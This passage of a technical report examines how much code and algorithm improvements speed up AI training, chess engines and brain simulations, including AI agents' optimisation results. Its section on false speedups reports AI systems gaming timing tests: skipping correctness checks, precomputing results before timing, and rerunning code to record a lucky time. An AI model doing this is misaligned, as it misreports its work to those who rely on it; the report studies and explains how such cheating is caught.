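The team's own record is a good example of a controlled comparison. Shortening the training run by 30 steps, from 1,440 to 1,410, saved 1.64 seconds on their development machine but left the loss at 3.283, above the target. They then added a small correction to the attention layers, which removes information that the model already gets by another route, and the shorter run reached the target. The extra operations made each step about 1.4% slower, which reduced the net saving to 0.55 seconds. Reporting only the final time would have hidden this slowdown.

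### Seven years of training GPT-2

The speedrun started from good code, so it doesn't measure any earlier implementation gains. A longer comparison starts in 2019, when OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 model for about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that reaching a slightly higher score on a set of 22 tests now takes three hours on eight H100s and costs about $73, a 600-fold fall.

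Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a rough breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (optimisation of the code) × 8 (better training text) = 600

Byrnes presents these numbers as a plausibility check and says he has no experience training language models. He chose the numbers to fit the known total, so the 2.5 is a guess.

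Gundlach reached a similar figure from Karpathy's 2024 version, which cost $672. He divided the original cost by about 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer operations, and attributed the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to better use of the chips. But his hardware figure gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice its ordinary 16-bit peak of 989. Utilisation can be calculated directly from his other figures:

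- **2019:** OpenAI used 32 devices of 420 TFLOP/s each for 168 hours, enough for 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at peak speed. Training 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁰, or 11% of that.
- **2024:** At $3.44 per hour, $672 pays for 195 H100-hours, enough for 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training on 30 billion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁰, or 39%.

On these figures, utilisation rose by a factor of 3.5. The least certain figure is the amount of text the model read in 2019, because OpenAI did not publish how many times it went through its data. Gundlach thinks the true amount could be three times higher or lower. If it was three times higher, OpenAI's utilisation was already 33% and has risen by a factor of only 1.2.

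Estimates that hold the hardware fixed can be much larger. METR cites Gundlach's estimate that GPT-2's total training cost has fallen by a factor of about 75 since 2019, and researcher Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware. Gundlach and Whitfill both find that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 per year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. Dividing by that reduction leaves a factor of 2 to 3 in Gundlach's estimate and 17 to 26 in Whitfill's.

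The difference is partly because Whitfill includes the move to 16-bit numbers, which this report counts as a change of method. But running the old and new programs on the same modern hardware also raises the implementation gain itself, because old code tends to run badly on new chips, as the second version of FlashAttention did on the H100. The gain then includes the benefit of adapting code to new chips, which is missed when each program is run on the hardware of its own time.

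Byrnes points out that this can lead to double counting. Suppose a company doubles the peak speed of its cluster, but slow connections between the new chips reduce utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They could fairly claim a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But a forecaster who multiplies that by the twofold hardware growth would expect training to run three times as fast, when it actually runs twice as fast. The hardware figure already includes the engineers' work, which was necessary to get the full benefit of the new chips.

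Byrnes guesses that optimising a fixed method on fixed hardware might make a "slapdash" first version 20 times faster, and a version from many months later still about 3 times faster. This speedup is limited because hardware utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Software progress that continues at the same rate for many years must therefore come mostly from something else.

### Chess programs on old and new computers

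Chess allows a longer comparison, because programs from different decades can play each other. The forum user hippke estimated how strong a modern program, Stockfish 8, would have been on old computers. hippke simulated the old hardware in about 10,000 games by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine, and used old benchmarks to convert each limit into a processor speed.

At 68 million instructions per second, Stockfish reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 2,850, roughly the level of world champion Garry Kasparov when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 could execute about 70 million instructions per second, whereas Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. hippke estimated that the advantage of modern software was, at its largest, equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or slightly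 more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on even older machines because they are too slow for any program to play well.

hippke calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that the computers of the 1990s could have done much more with better software. It is not a software optimisation gap, however, because Stockfish and the older programs use different methods. Stockfish decides more cleverly which moves to ignore and judges positions better. It also represents the board in ways that save processor cycles, which is closer to an implementation gain. One could separate the two by measuring how many positions each program needs to reach a given strength and how long it takes per position:

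total gain = (old positions ÷ new positions) × (old time per position ÷ new time per position)

hippke's results give only the total, so the implementation gain in chess could be anywhere from small to substantial.

The reverse test puts an old program on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke first tried Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the gap was too large to measure this way. The programs' published ratings had led hippke to expect about one draw in 2,199 games.

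A comparison between two versions of Stockfish worked better. Version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match version 13, from 2021. Over the same period, the speed of a good desktop processor rose about eightfold. Software therefore accounts for log 32 ÷ log (32 × 8), or 63%, of the combined progress. hippke reached a similar result by giving the old version eight times as much computing power. This closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list, leaving 50% to 70% for software. All of these games were fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the split between hardware and software could differ in longer ones.

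Memory could bias the tests on simulated old computers in either direction. Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory in hippke's first experiment, far more than a normal 486 machine, but the amount changes its rating by only a few points. A 1990s processor also waited fewer cycles for its memory than a modern one does, which would favor the old machines. In benchmarks, however, a 150 MHz Pentium examined only about 20 positions per million instructions, against 47 for a recent AMD chip. Old machines would therefore have run Stockfish at less than half the speed that a comparison of instruction rates suggests, a small correction next to a factor of 100 or more.

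The result may not apply outside chess. The obvious way to add two numbers, for example, is already close to the best possible. People have also spent decades developing tricks that work only for chess. Neural networks seem to behave differently too. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to play at the same level on a simulated 200 MHz Pentium. Larger networks may not fit in an old computer's memory, in which case better code would not be enough to make up the difference.

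### Estimates for whole fields

Broader estimates of algorithmic progress mostly count operations, so they miss almost all gains from better implementation. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) covers 113 families of algorithms, where each family solves one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm, while 30% to 43% had improved at least as much as hardware for moderately large problems. The paper compares how the theoretical number of steps grows with problem size and ignores constant factors. By this measure, Leiserson's 53,000-fold speedup would count as no progress, because all ten versions perform the same number of multiplications and additions.

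Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown counted the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to match the performance of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The number fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold per year. Because they counted operations rather than time, this figure excludes gains from kernels that do the same arithmetic faster.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results. The model implies that the FLOP needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. That is far more than a few better kernels could explain, even if the estimate included some of their gains.

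*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which inventions were responsible by training small models with and without each one and comparing the FLOP needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half of the computation. Combining them gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements overlapped heavily. Adding published estimates for other inventions and better data raised the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

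They found most of the missing progress in changes that save more computation as models grow. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increased with the amount of computing power. Extended to the scale of 2023, the trend gives a factor of 352. A better rule for choosing model size and the amount of text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6, for a total of around 3,360. The first two factors make up 88% of the total on the logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had tested for this kind of effect and found it negligible. One weakness of the new estimate is that it extends a trend over several orders of magnitude from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters.

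None of the 3,360-fold gain comes from faster implementation, because a program that performs the same FLOP faster scores exactly 1 (no gain) by this method. Gundlach and colleagues name FlashAttention as an advance that their measure does not count. The measure probably also understates the benefit of switching to transformers. An LSTM must finish one token before starting the next, while a transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, so it makes much better use of a GPU for the same number of operations.

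The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for graphics processors. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary transformers.

Estimates based on cost include implementation gains, along with much else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, defines software progress in *AI software progress* as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. Its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) measures cost instead, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold per year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents under 18 months later.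 That is a 750-fold fall, compared with 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

Such a price depends on the chips, the serving software, the provider's profit margin and, probably most of all, the size of the model. By an earlier estimate, the computation needed to run models of a given quality falls threefold each year. Byrnes attributes this fall mainly to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. This is an algorithmic gain, because the small model may need only a fraction of the operations.

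SGLang's fivefold gain on unchanged chips gives a rough limit on what better serving software contributed. If better code had made the science test five times cheaper, other causes would still have to account for a factor of 150.

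## How much effort a speedup costs, and how AI systems change it

Finding a speedup takes work, whether it comes from faster code or a better algorithm. Plotting the speedup against the hours of work gives an effort curve, which usually rises steeply at first and then flattens. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published three points on such a curve in its system cards, which describe what a new model can do. The points come from a test in which a model has to make a slow kernel run faster. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview equates a 4-fold speedup with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours.

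| Hours of human work | Speedup | Average gain per additional hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | |
| 8 | 200 | 75% |
| 40 | 300 | 1.3% |

Anthropic uses these points as thresholds for grading models, so they show only roughly how a person would progress.

The curve flattens because programmers usually fix the largest and most obvious losses first. Using idle processor cores can take minutes to set up and multiply a program's speed, as it did in Leiserson's matrix example. After that, each remaining loss takes up a smaller share of the running time, so by Amdahl's law, removing it gives a smaller speedup. Small speedups are also harder to confirm because running times vary by chance.

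The NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer curve of speedup against effort. In July 2026, METR estimated that contestants had put about 1,650 hours into the first 82 records, worth about $250,000 at $150 an hour. The first $50,000 or so of work produced a speedup of about 14 times, at around $200 for each 1%. The remaining $200,000 produced a further speedup of 2.3 times, at around $2,500 for each 1%. The early gains cost more than these figures suggest, because most of those records used known techniques and the estimate leaves out the time their inventors spent.

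These figures are rough. METR interviewed two contestants who had together set 25 of the records, and they estimated that six of these took about 140 hours for a combined gain of 9.8%. For the other records, METR had an AI model estimate the hours from the code and the discussions around it. On the records that had both kinds of estimate, the model's total was 37% below the contestants', so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58. The contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them spent about 70 hours on their first record, mostly learning how the program worked, and about 10 minutes on their latest.

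Surprisingly, the effort needed for a 1% speedup hardly changed as the record time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. METR doubts that it would stay constant over a wider range.

### Anthropic's optimisation tests

Anthropic also tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small language model. A skilled person takes 4 to 8 hours to make this code about four times faster. The table shows how successive Claude models did on both tests.

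| Model | Training code (average speedup) | Kernel (best speedup) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | about 3 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 190 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 52 | 399 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 70 | |

The figure of 70 is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as reported by the training company Data Science Dojo. Anthropic has since stopped relying on these tests, and did not run them for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 because recent models had already passed the highest human baselines on many of them. METR (2026) evaluated the newer Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic.

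Between May 2025 and June 2026, the models went from slightly less than the speedup a person achieves in a working day to about 17 times that speedup. Gains this large are possible only because the starting code is so slow. If a program becomes 70 times faster without a change of method, its first version ran at no more than 1/70, or 1.4%, of the speed the hardware allowed. The professional training runs described earlier reached roughly 20% to 43% of peak, so nobody could make them 70 times faster by rewriting the same calculation.

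The kernel result shrinks in the same way when the comparison starts from better code. The model's speedup of 399 is twice what Anthropic expects from 8 hours of skilled human work and 1.33 times what it expects from 40 hours. The model therefore did more than a week's worth of skilled work, but somebody who already had the 40-hour version would gain only a third in speed.

The kernel scores are also less stable than the training scores, because each is the best of several attempts. Opus 4.6 scored lower than the model before it when both used the standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). It reached 427 with an experimental scaffold, which is higher than Mythos Preview later scored with the standard one.

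### Results on better starting code

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 12 programs that worked correctly but were deliberately slow, with problems such as poor compiler settings, missing vector instructions, awkward memory access and unused cores. The agents had to measure where the time went, change the code and check that the results were still correct. Across the seven combinations of model and agent software, the geometric mean speedup ranged from 3.1 to 9.9 times.

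The results varied widely between tasks. On one task, which mostly involved build settings, the agents using GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 sped up the code by only 12% to 28%. Opus 4.7 made a text-processing program 23.5 times as fast with one kind of agent software and 1.04 times as fast with another. Each combination of model and agent software ran only once on each task, so part of this difference may be chance.

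The agents also tended to stop too early. In a small follow-up on two tasks, a fresh agent received the first agent's code and notes and continued the work. In eight trials, this second session made the programs a further 2% to 148% faster. The speedup from a single session can therefore understate what an agent could achieve with more effort.

**Ordinary neural-network code.** In early 2025, METR built KernelAgent, a system that used language models to rewrite pieces of PyTorch code as GPU kernels. It made the code 1.81 times faster on average, for about $20 per task. PyTorch already uses tuned kernels for common operations, so there was less to gain than in Anthropic's tests. The models are long out of date, but the price is still informative, since $20 buys eight minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

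**Working software.** In *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) collected 65 changes by developers that had sped up four large Java projects. They gave the original code to four models from 2025 and timed the results with the developers' benchmarks. The models usually produced working patches, and a few beat the human solution, but on average the developers did better in three of the four projects. Unlike today's agents, the models could not run the program to see where it spent its time.

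The developers' own speedups show that the gap varies widely within professional software. In Netty, a networking library, they ranged from a factor of 1.06 to 6.3, averaging 1.8. In Kafka, a system for handling streams of data, the largest was a factor of 1,401. These benchmarks test small parts of a program, so the whole program usually gains far less. The sample also includes only changes that worked, which makes large gains look more common than they are.

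Agents themselves now propose such changes to public projects. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance changes proposed by agents with 1,130 proposed by people, up to June 2026. The two groups used similar techniques, but maintainers accepted 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the people's. Acceptance also depends on readability and on how much maintainers trust the contributor, so the difference does not show that the agents' code was slower.

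AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best in automatic tests. Google reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had achieved an average speedup of 23% on a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train the company's Gemini models, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. The optimization took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering work. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster.

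The small effect on training is an example of Amdahl's law. A 23% increase in speed cuts a kernel's running time by 18.7%. If that shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the original running time. At Google's scale, a saving of 1% is worth a lot of money, but it hardly changes an estimate of how much hardware a training run needs.

**The NanoGPT record.** METR used its estimate of human costs to measure how well agents improve code that many people have already tuned. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below this budget. If a human needs $2,500 for each 1% improvement, an agent that achieves a 1.3% improvement after spending about $3,300 has a horizon of about $3,300.

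METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including compute costs, and as many as 32 H100 chips. The models started from a record set in March 2026 and worked for up to five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively, comparable to one or two human contributions.

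The horizon depends strongly on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The size of the speedup is more robust, because the agents made little extra progress as they spent more money. METR's set-up was probably inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, but METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have led to much larger speedups. The starting program already contained some improvements found by AI, which left fewer easy gains.

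Newer models have done much better than these. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models in a related contest to improve the optimiser, so the gains are algorithmic. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting program and the human record, and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Claude Fable 5 had closed about 41% after one day and 82% after almost nine days. Like the human contestants, it kept finding improvements, but more slowly as time went on.

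*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report on public models, found that these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, so the newer model reduced the human time needed for the same speedup by a factor of about 1.8. The study did not compare either group with people working without AI.

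### How a speedup can be false

A program can appear faster because it gives wrong results, returns a stored answer, or does some of its work outside the timed period. AI agents readily find such shortcuts when their score depends only on measured time.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing GPU kernels, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel with a claimed 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program, which let some kernels skip the correctness check. The company retracted the affected claims and said it would revise its paper.

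In Anthropic's training test, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the calculation into a function that the test program called before it started timing. The timed part then only had to look up the result. Anthropic's software searches the record of each attempt for signs of cheating, and people check the highest-scoring attempts. Anthropic excluded the invalid attempts from its results.

Some cases are harder to judge. In PERFOPT-Bench, one agent studied how the benchmark tested the program and rewrote it to suit those tests. Engineers do something similar when they tune software for the data it usually handles, which can be sensible. Cui and colleagues judge a speedup by whether it persists on equivalent new data. On one task, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 independently found the same way to construct the expected answers without a general solution. The researchers threw out such results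 and repeated the tasks under stricter rules.

Chance can also produce a false speedup. In another case from Anthropic's card, Mythos Preview finished optimising a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, most with identical code, to try for a lucky measurement. The typical time was 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as its "NEW BEST". That is 1.4% faster, or about two standard deviations below the typical time. If run times are normally distributed, chance alone produces a time at least this fast about once in 44 runs, or three or four times in 160.

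The remedy is to average many fresh runs, because the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of their number:

uncertainty of the average = standard deviation of one run ÷ √(number of runs)

In this example, one run has a standard deviation of about 0.7%. Averaging 8 runs reduces the uncertainty to 0.25%, and averaging 40 reduces it to 0.11%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs, so confirming the last small gains on the effort curve takes many more runs than confirming the first large ones. By rerunning each of its agents' claimed improvements at least 40 times, METR found that the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 was only noise.

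Even a real speedup may be of little use to anyone else. Opus 4.8 let the NanoGPT program train past its planned end and stop as soon as the loss reached the target. The contest's maintainer rejected this change as too closely fitted to that one threshold. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

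*GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, describes a move towards stricter tests of GPU kernels. The tests run each kernel in several configurations and use tools that detect memory errors or show what the chip is doing. Comparing a kernel's speed with the hardware's limit also helps, because a kernel that seems to finish faster than the chip could do the work must have skipped some of it or used a different method.

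Developers and AI agents check speedups less carefully in everyday practice. In Peng and colleagues' sample, about four-fifths of the changes made by agents and by people came with some evidence that they worked, but only about 42% of all changes in each group included a performance figure. The agents used benchmarks less often (46.1% against 57.2%) and more often argued from the code alone, although this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

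### Does cheap AI labour close the gap?

One view is that AI will soon close software optimisation gaps everywhere, because the main reason for leaving code slow was the cost of programmers' time. KernelAgent's figures show how much the calculation changes. The running time at which an optimisation pays for itself is

break-even time = cost of the work ÷ (hourly price of the hardware × share of time saved)

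A 1.81-fold speedup saves 45% of the running time. At $3.44 per hour for an H100, the price in the GPT-2 example, $20 of AI work pays for itself if the original program would have run for at least 13 hours. An engineer who achieved the same speedup in an eight-hour day would cost $1,200, and the original program would have to run for about 780 hours to recover that cost. Much research code runs for between 13 and 780 hours.

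The opposing view is that the most important code is already close to its limit. The best attention kernels are within a factor of 1.4 of peak on long texts, and well-run training could become at most about 2.5 times faster. The AI results fit this view. Agents sped up poor code by factors of tens or hundreds, programs with built-in flaws by 3 to 10, ordinary PyTorch code by 1.8, Google's kernels by 1.2 to 1.3 and the NanoGPT record by about 1.01. These results come from different models and tasks, but even the newest models cannot exceed the hardware limit.

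For a while after a new chip or model comes out, even important code can be sped up more than usual, as with Vera Rubin and DeepSeek V4. If agents can retune the code in days, as AlphaEvolve did for Google's kernels, companies will get the speedup sooner, although the final speed may be no higher.

Even if AI agents make programming labour cheap, they still need hardware for their experiments, and somebody has to check the results and maintain the new code. These needs matter least for small programs with a clear test of correctness and most for large systems that many people depend on.

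The two views are compatible, because they concern different code. Suppose an organisation spends 90% of its computing time on well-tuned programs that could run 1.5 times faster, and 10% on neglected ones that could run 50 times faster. If AI achieved all of this, the same work would take

0.9 ÷ 1.5 + 0.1 ÷ 50 = 0.602

of the original time, an overall speedup of 1.66. These shares are invented, but the result hardly depends on the factor of 50: even if the neglected programs took no time at all, the overall speedup would be only 1.67. Cheap optimisation can therefore transform what a research group gets from its own slow program while barely changing how much computing the largest AI companies need.

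## Brain simulations: the same model run faster

Brain simulators are research programs that relatively few people run, so their software optimisation gap could be large. This gap also matters because some estimates of the brain's computing power start from the computing power that simulations need. Several teams have run the same model of a small piece of cortex with different programs and machines, and their results show roughly how much of the speedup came from better software.

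### One time step of a spiking-neuron simulation

Neurons communicate by sending brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through contact points called synapses. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models of this. Each neuron has a voltage V and an input current I, and both fade over time. Incoming spikes raise or lower the current. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and its voltage drops to a fixed value.

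A simulator typically moves time forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and repeats three operations:

1. **Update.** The program calculates the new state of every neuron:
   - V_new = a × V_old + b × I_old + c
   - I_new = d × I_old + the input due in this step
2. **Exchange.** Each process (a copy of the program that handles some of the neurons) tells the others which of its neurons have sent a spike.
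3. **Deliver.** For each spike, the program looks up the sender's synapses. Each synapse has a target neuron, a strength (its weight) and a delay. The program adds the weight to the target's list of future inputs, at the step when the spike is due to arrive. With a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, that is 15 steps ahead.

The program calculates the constants a to d once, at the start. If the voltage decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds and the current with one of 0.5 milliseconds, then a = e^(−0.1/10) = 0.990 and d = e^(−0.1/0.5) = 0.819. Each update takes six operations, not counting the threshold check.

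This is very little arithmetic. The cortex model has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, a review of the attempts to speed it up, count 2.47 million spikes in ten simulated seconds. These cause 9.6 billion synaptic events, meaning arrivals of one spike at one synapse. One simulated second therefore needs about

- 77,169 neurons × 10,000 steps × 6 operations ≈ 4.6 billion FLOP for updates
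- 960 million events × 1 addition ≈ 1 billion FLOP for delivery

The server in Leiserson's matrix example could do this in 7 milliseconds at its peak of 836 billion FLOP/s. When the model first came out, a simulated second took several minutes.

Delivery is slow because the targets of each sender are scattered across memory. The program stores a sender's synapses together, so it can read those in order, but if a target's input list is not in the cache, the processor has to fetch a 64-byte cache line to change a single number. A 3 GHz core that waited 100 cycles for main memory at every event would deliver 30 million events per second, and would need 32 seconds to deliver the events of one simulated second.

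Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, reduced this waiting time in NEST, a widely used simulator for ordinary processors. In one version, the program reads a batch of synapses and notes where their targets are, then requests all of those memory locations at once and adds the weights when the data arrives. In another, it reads synapses a few places ahead of the targets it is updating. Such changes cut simulation time by up to 50%, although an earlier analysis had predicted that these techniques could not hide the delays effectively. These are implementation gains because the program still performs the same additions.

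Exchanging spikes becomes the larger problem when many machines share a network. No process can move on until it has every spike that could affect its neurons, so the time between exchanges can't exceed the shortest synaptic delay, which is 0.1 milliseconds in the cortex model. The messages are small, and most of the time spent sending them is a fixed delay per message. In Pronold and colleagues' test, delivery took up most of the simulation time on up to 512 processes, but exchange took a growing share beyond that.

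### One square millimetre of cortex

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published the cortex model in 2014. It represents all the neurons and synapses below one square millimetre of the brain's surface, in four layers that each have one excitatory and one inhibitory group of neurons. Because the model has a realistic number of synapses per neuron, researchers don't have to guess how a scaled-down network would differ from a full-size one, and it became a standard test for brain simulators.

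The real-time factor is the time a simulation takes divided by the biological time it covers. The table shows some of the results Senk and colleagues collected. The years refer to journal publication, which sometimes came after a preprint. SpiNNaker is a computer that the University of Manchester designed to simulate spiking neurons, and GeNN and NeuronGPU are simulators for graphics cards. FPGAs are chips whose circuits users can reconfigure.

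| Year | Simulator and hardware | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | NEST, 12 machines with Intel processors | 2.47 | 9.94 |
| 2018 | GeNN, V100 card | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | NeuronGPU, RTX 2080 Ti card | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 2021 | GeNN, Titan RTX card | 0.70 | |
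| 2022 | NEST, one machine with AMD processors | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2023 | GeNN, RTX 4090 card | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 | 0.048 |

Senk and colleagues describe the progress as two orders of magnitude in both time and energy, but the exact factor depends on the starting point. From NEST's fastest run in 2018 to neuroAIx in 2023, time fell 49-fold and energy 207-fold. From GeNN in 2018, which was already faster than NEST and used far less energy, time fell 37-fold and energy 10-fold. The newest entry on the benchmark's results page, *Performance benchmarking* in the PD14 model documentation, is also from 2023, so faster versions may exist by now.

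A result counts only if the simulated neurons' firing rates, the irregularity of their spikes and the correlations between them match reference data. This test is fairly lenient. A program can replace the individual weights of a group of synapses with their average without changing these statistics, and it can recalculate connections from random numbers instead of storing them. Both shortcuts save a lot of memory traffic, but a simulation of learning has to store individual weights because they change. Some entries also replace the random background input with a constant current, which takes less computation. The speedups in the table therefore aren't all for exactly the same computation.

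### SpiNNaker: from 20 to 1 on the same chip

SpiNNaker's results are useful because the chip did not change between 2018 and 2019. It has 18 simple cores running at 200 MHz. Its designers had planned for steps of one millisecond, but the cortex model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. In the 2018 simulation, each neuron core handled up to 80 neurons and all the spikes they received. To make sure every core would finish in time, the developers allowed 400,000 clock cycles per step. At 200 MHz, that takes 2 milliseconds, 20 times as long as the 0.1 milliseconds being simulated.

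*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) reduced the allowance to 20,000 cycles, which is exactly real time. It divided the work among specialised cores. One core updates 64 neurons, others process incoming spikes for it, and another generates the random background input. The cores share results through shared memory, which greatly reduces the number of messages. The new version also looks up each spike in a table with 4 entries instead of more than 1,000. These and other changes cut the time to process one spike by 31%.

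Better software was not the only reason for the 20-fold speedup. The new version used 4,840 cores with constant input and 6,050 with random input, up from 1,924. Dividing by the increase in cores gives

- constant input: 20 × 1,924 ÷ 4,840 ≈ 8
- random input: 20 × 1,924 ÷ 6,050 ≈ 6

By number of boards, 12 instead of 6, the speedup is a factor of 10.

Rhodes and colleagues also changed the neurons' starting voltages. In the old version, many neurons started above the threshold, so the network produced over 4,000 spikes in the first step, compared with about 25 in a typical one. Since every step gets the same amount of time, the busiest steps determine how fast the machine can run. Even with the new starting values, some cores could not keep up at busy moments and discarded the spikes they had not processed by the end of the step. This lost 3.0% of synaptic events with constant input and 0.8%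 with random input. The statistics still matched those of NEST, but because the program skipped some of the work, it does not pass the strict test for an implementation gain. The software improvement per core was therefore somewhat less than a factor of 6 to 8.

Energy per event fell by a factor of 7, from 4.4 to 0.60 microjoules. Much of this saving comes from finishing sooner. The machine used 6.59 kilowatt-hours in 12 hours of simulating, compared with 4.93 when idle over the same length of time, so three-quarters of its consumption did not depend on the simulation.

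### Two programs on the same graphics card

The comparison between NeuronGPU and GeNN is more direct, because Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran both on the same GPUs in *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (2020). NeuronGPU sorts each neuron's connections by delay, so it does not have to compare every waiting spike with every possible delay.

| Card | GeNN (seconds per simulated second) | NeuronGPU | Ratio |
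|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2.16 | 1.64 | 1.32 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.33 |

The real difference may be smaller. GeNN's developers had measured 1.84 seconds with the same version of their program on a V100, which would make NeuronGPU only 12% faster. On the RTX 4090, GeNN was faster, with a real-time factor of 0.27 compared with 0.39 for NEST GPU, the later name for NeuronGPU. The software optimisation gap between two specialised programs whose developers compete on this benchmark is therefore probably well under a factor of 2.

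Golosio and colleagues also report that NeuronGPU was 59 times faster than NEST running on an eight-core desktop processor, where one simulated second took 62.7 seconds. On a 128-core machine, NEST later took 0.67 seconds, faster than NeuronGPU on either card in the table. As with the early claims about graphics processors, the 59-fold speedup mostly reflects the choice of processor for the comparison.

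GeNN became 6.8 times faster between 2018 and 2023 while moving from a V100 to an RTX 4090. Senk and colleagues consider the contributions of software and hardware unclear, because each new result used both a newer program and a newer card. Two results on similar cards allow a rough estimate. GeNN's real-time factor fell from 1.40 for version 3.2 on an RTX 2080 Ti to 0.70 for version 4.4 on a Titan RTX, a slightly larger card of the same generation. Software therefore made GeNN at most about 2 times faster between these versions. Newer cards probably account for most of the remaining factor of 3.4.

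### NEST on newer processors

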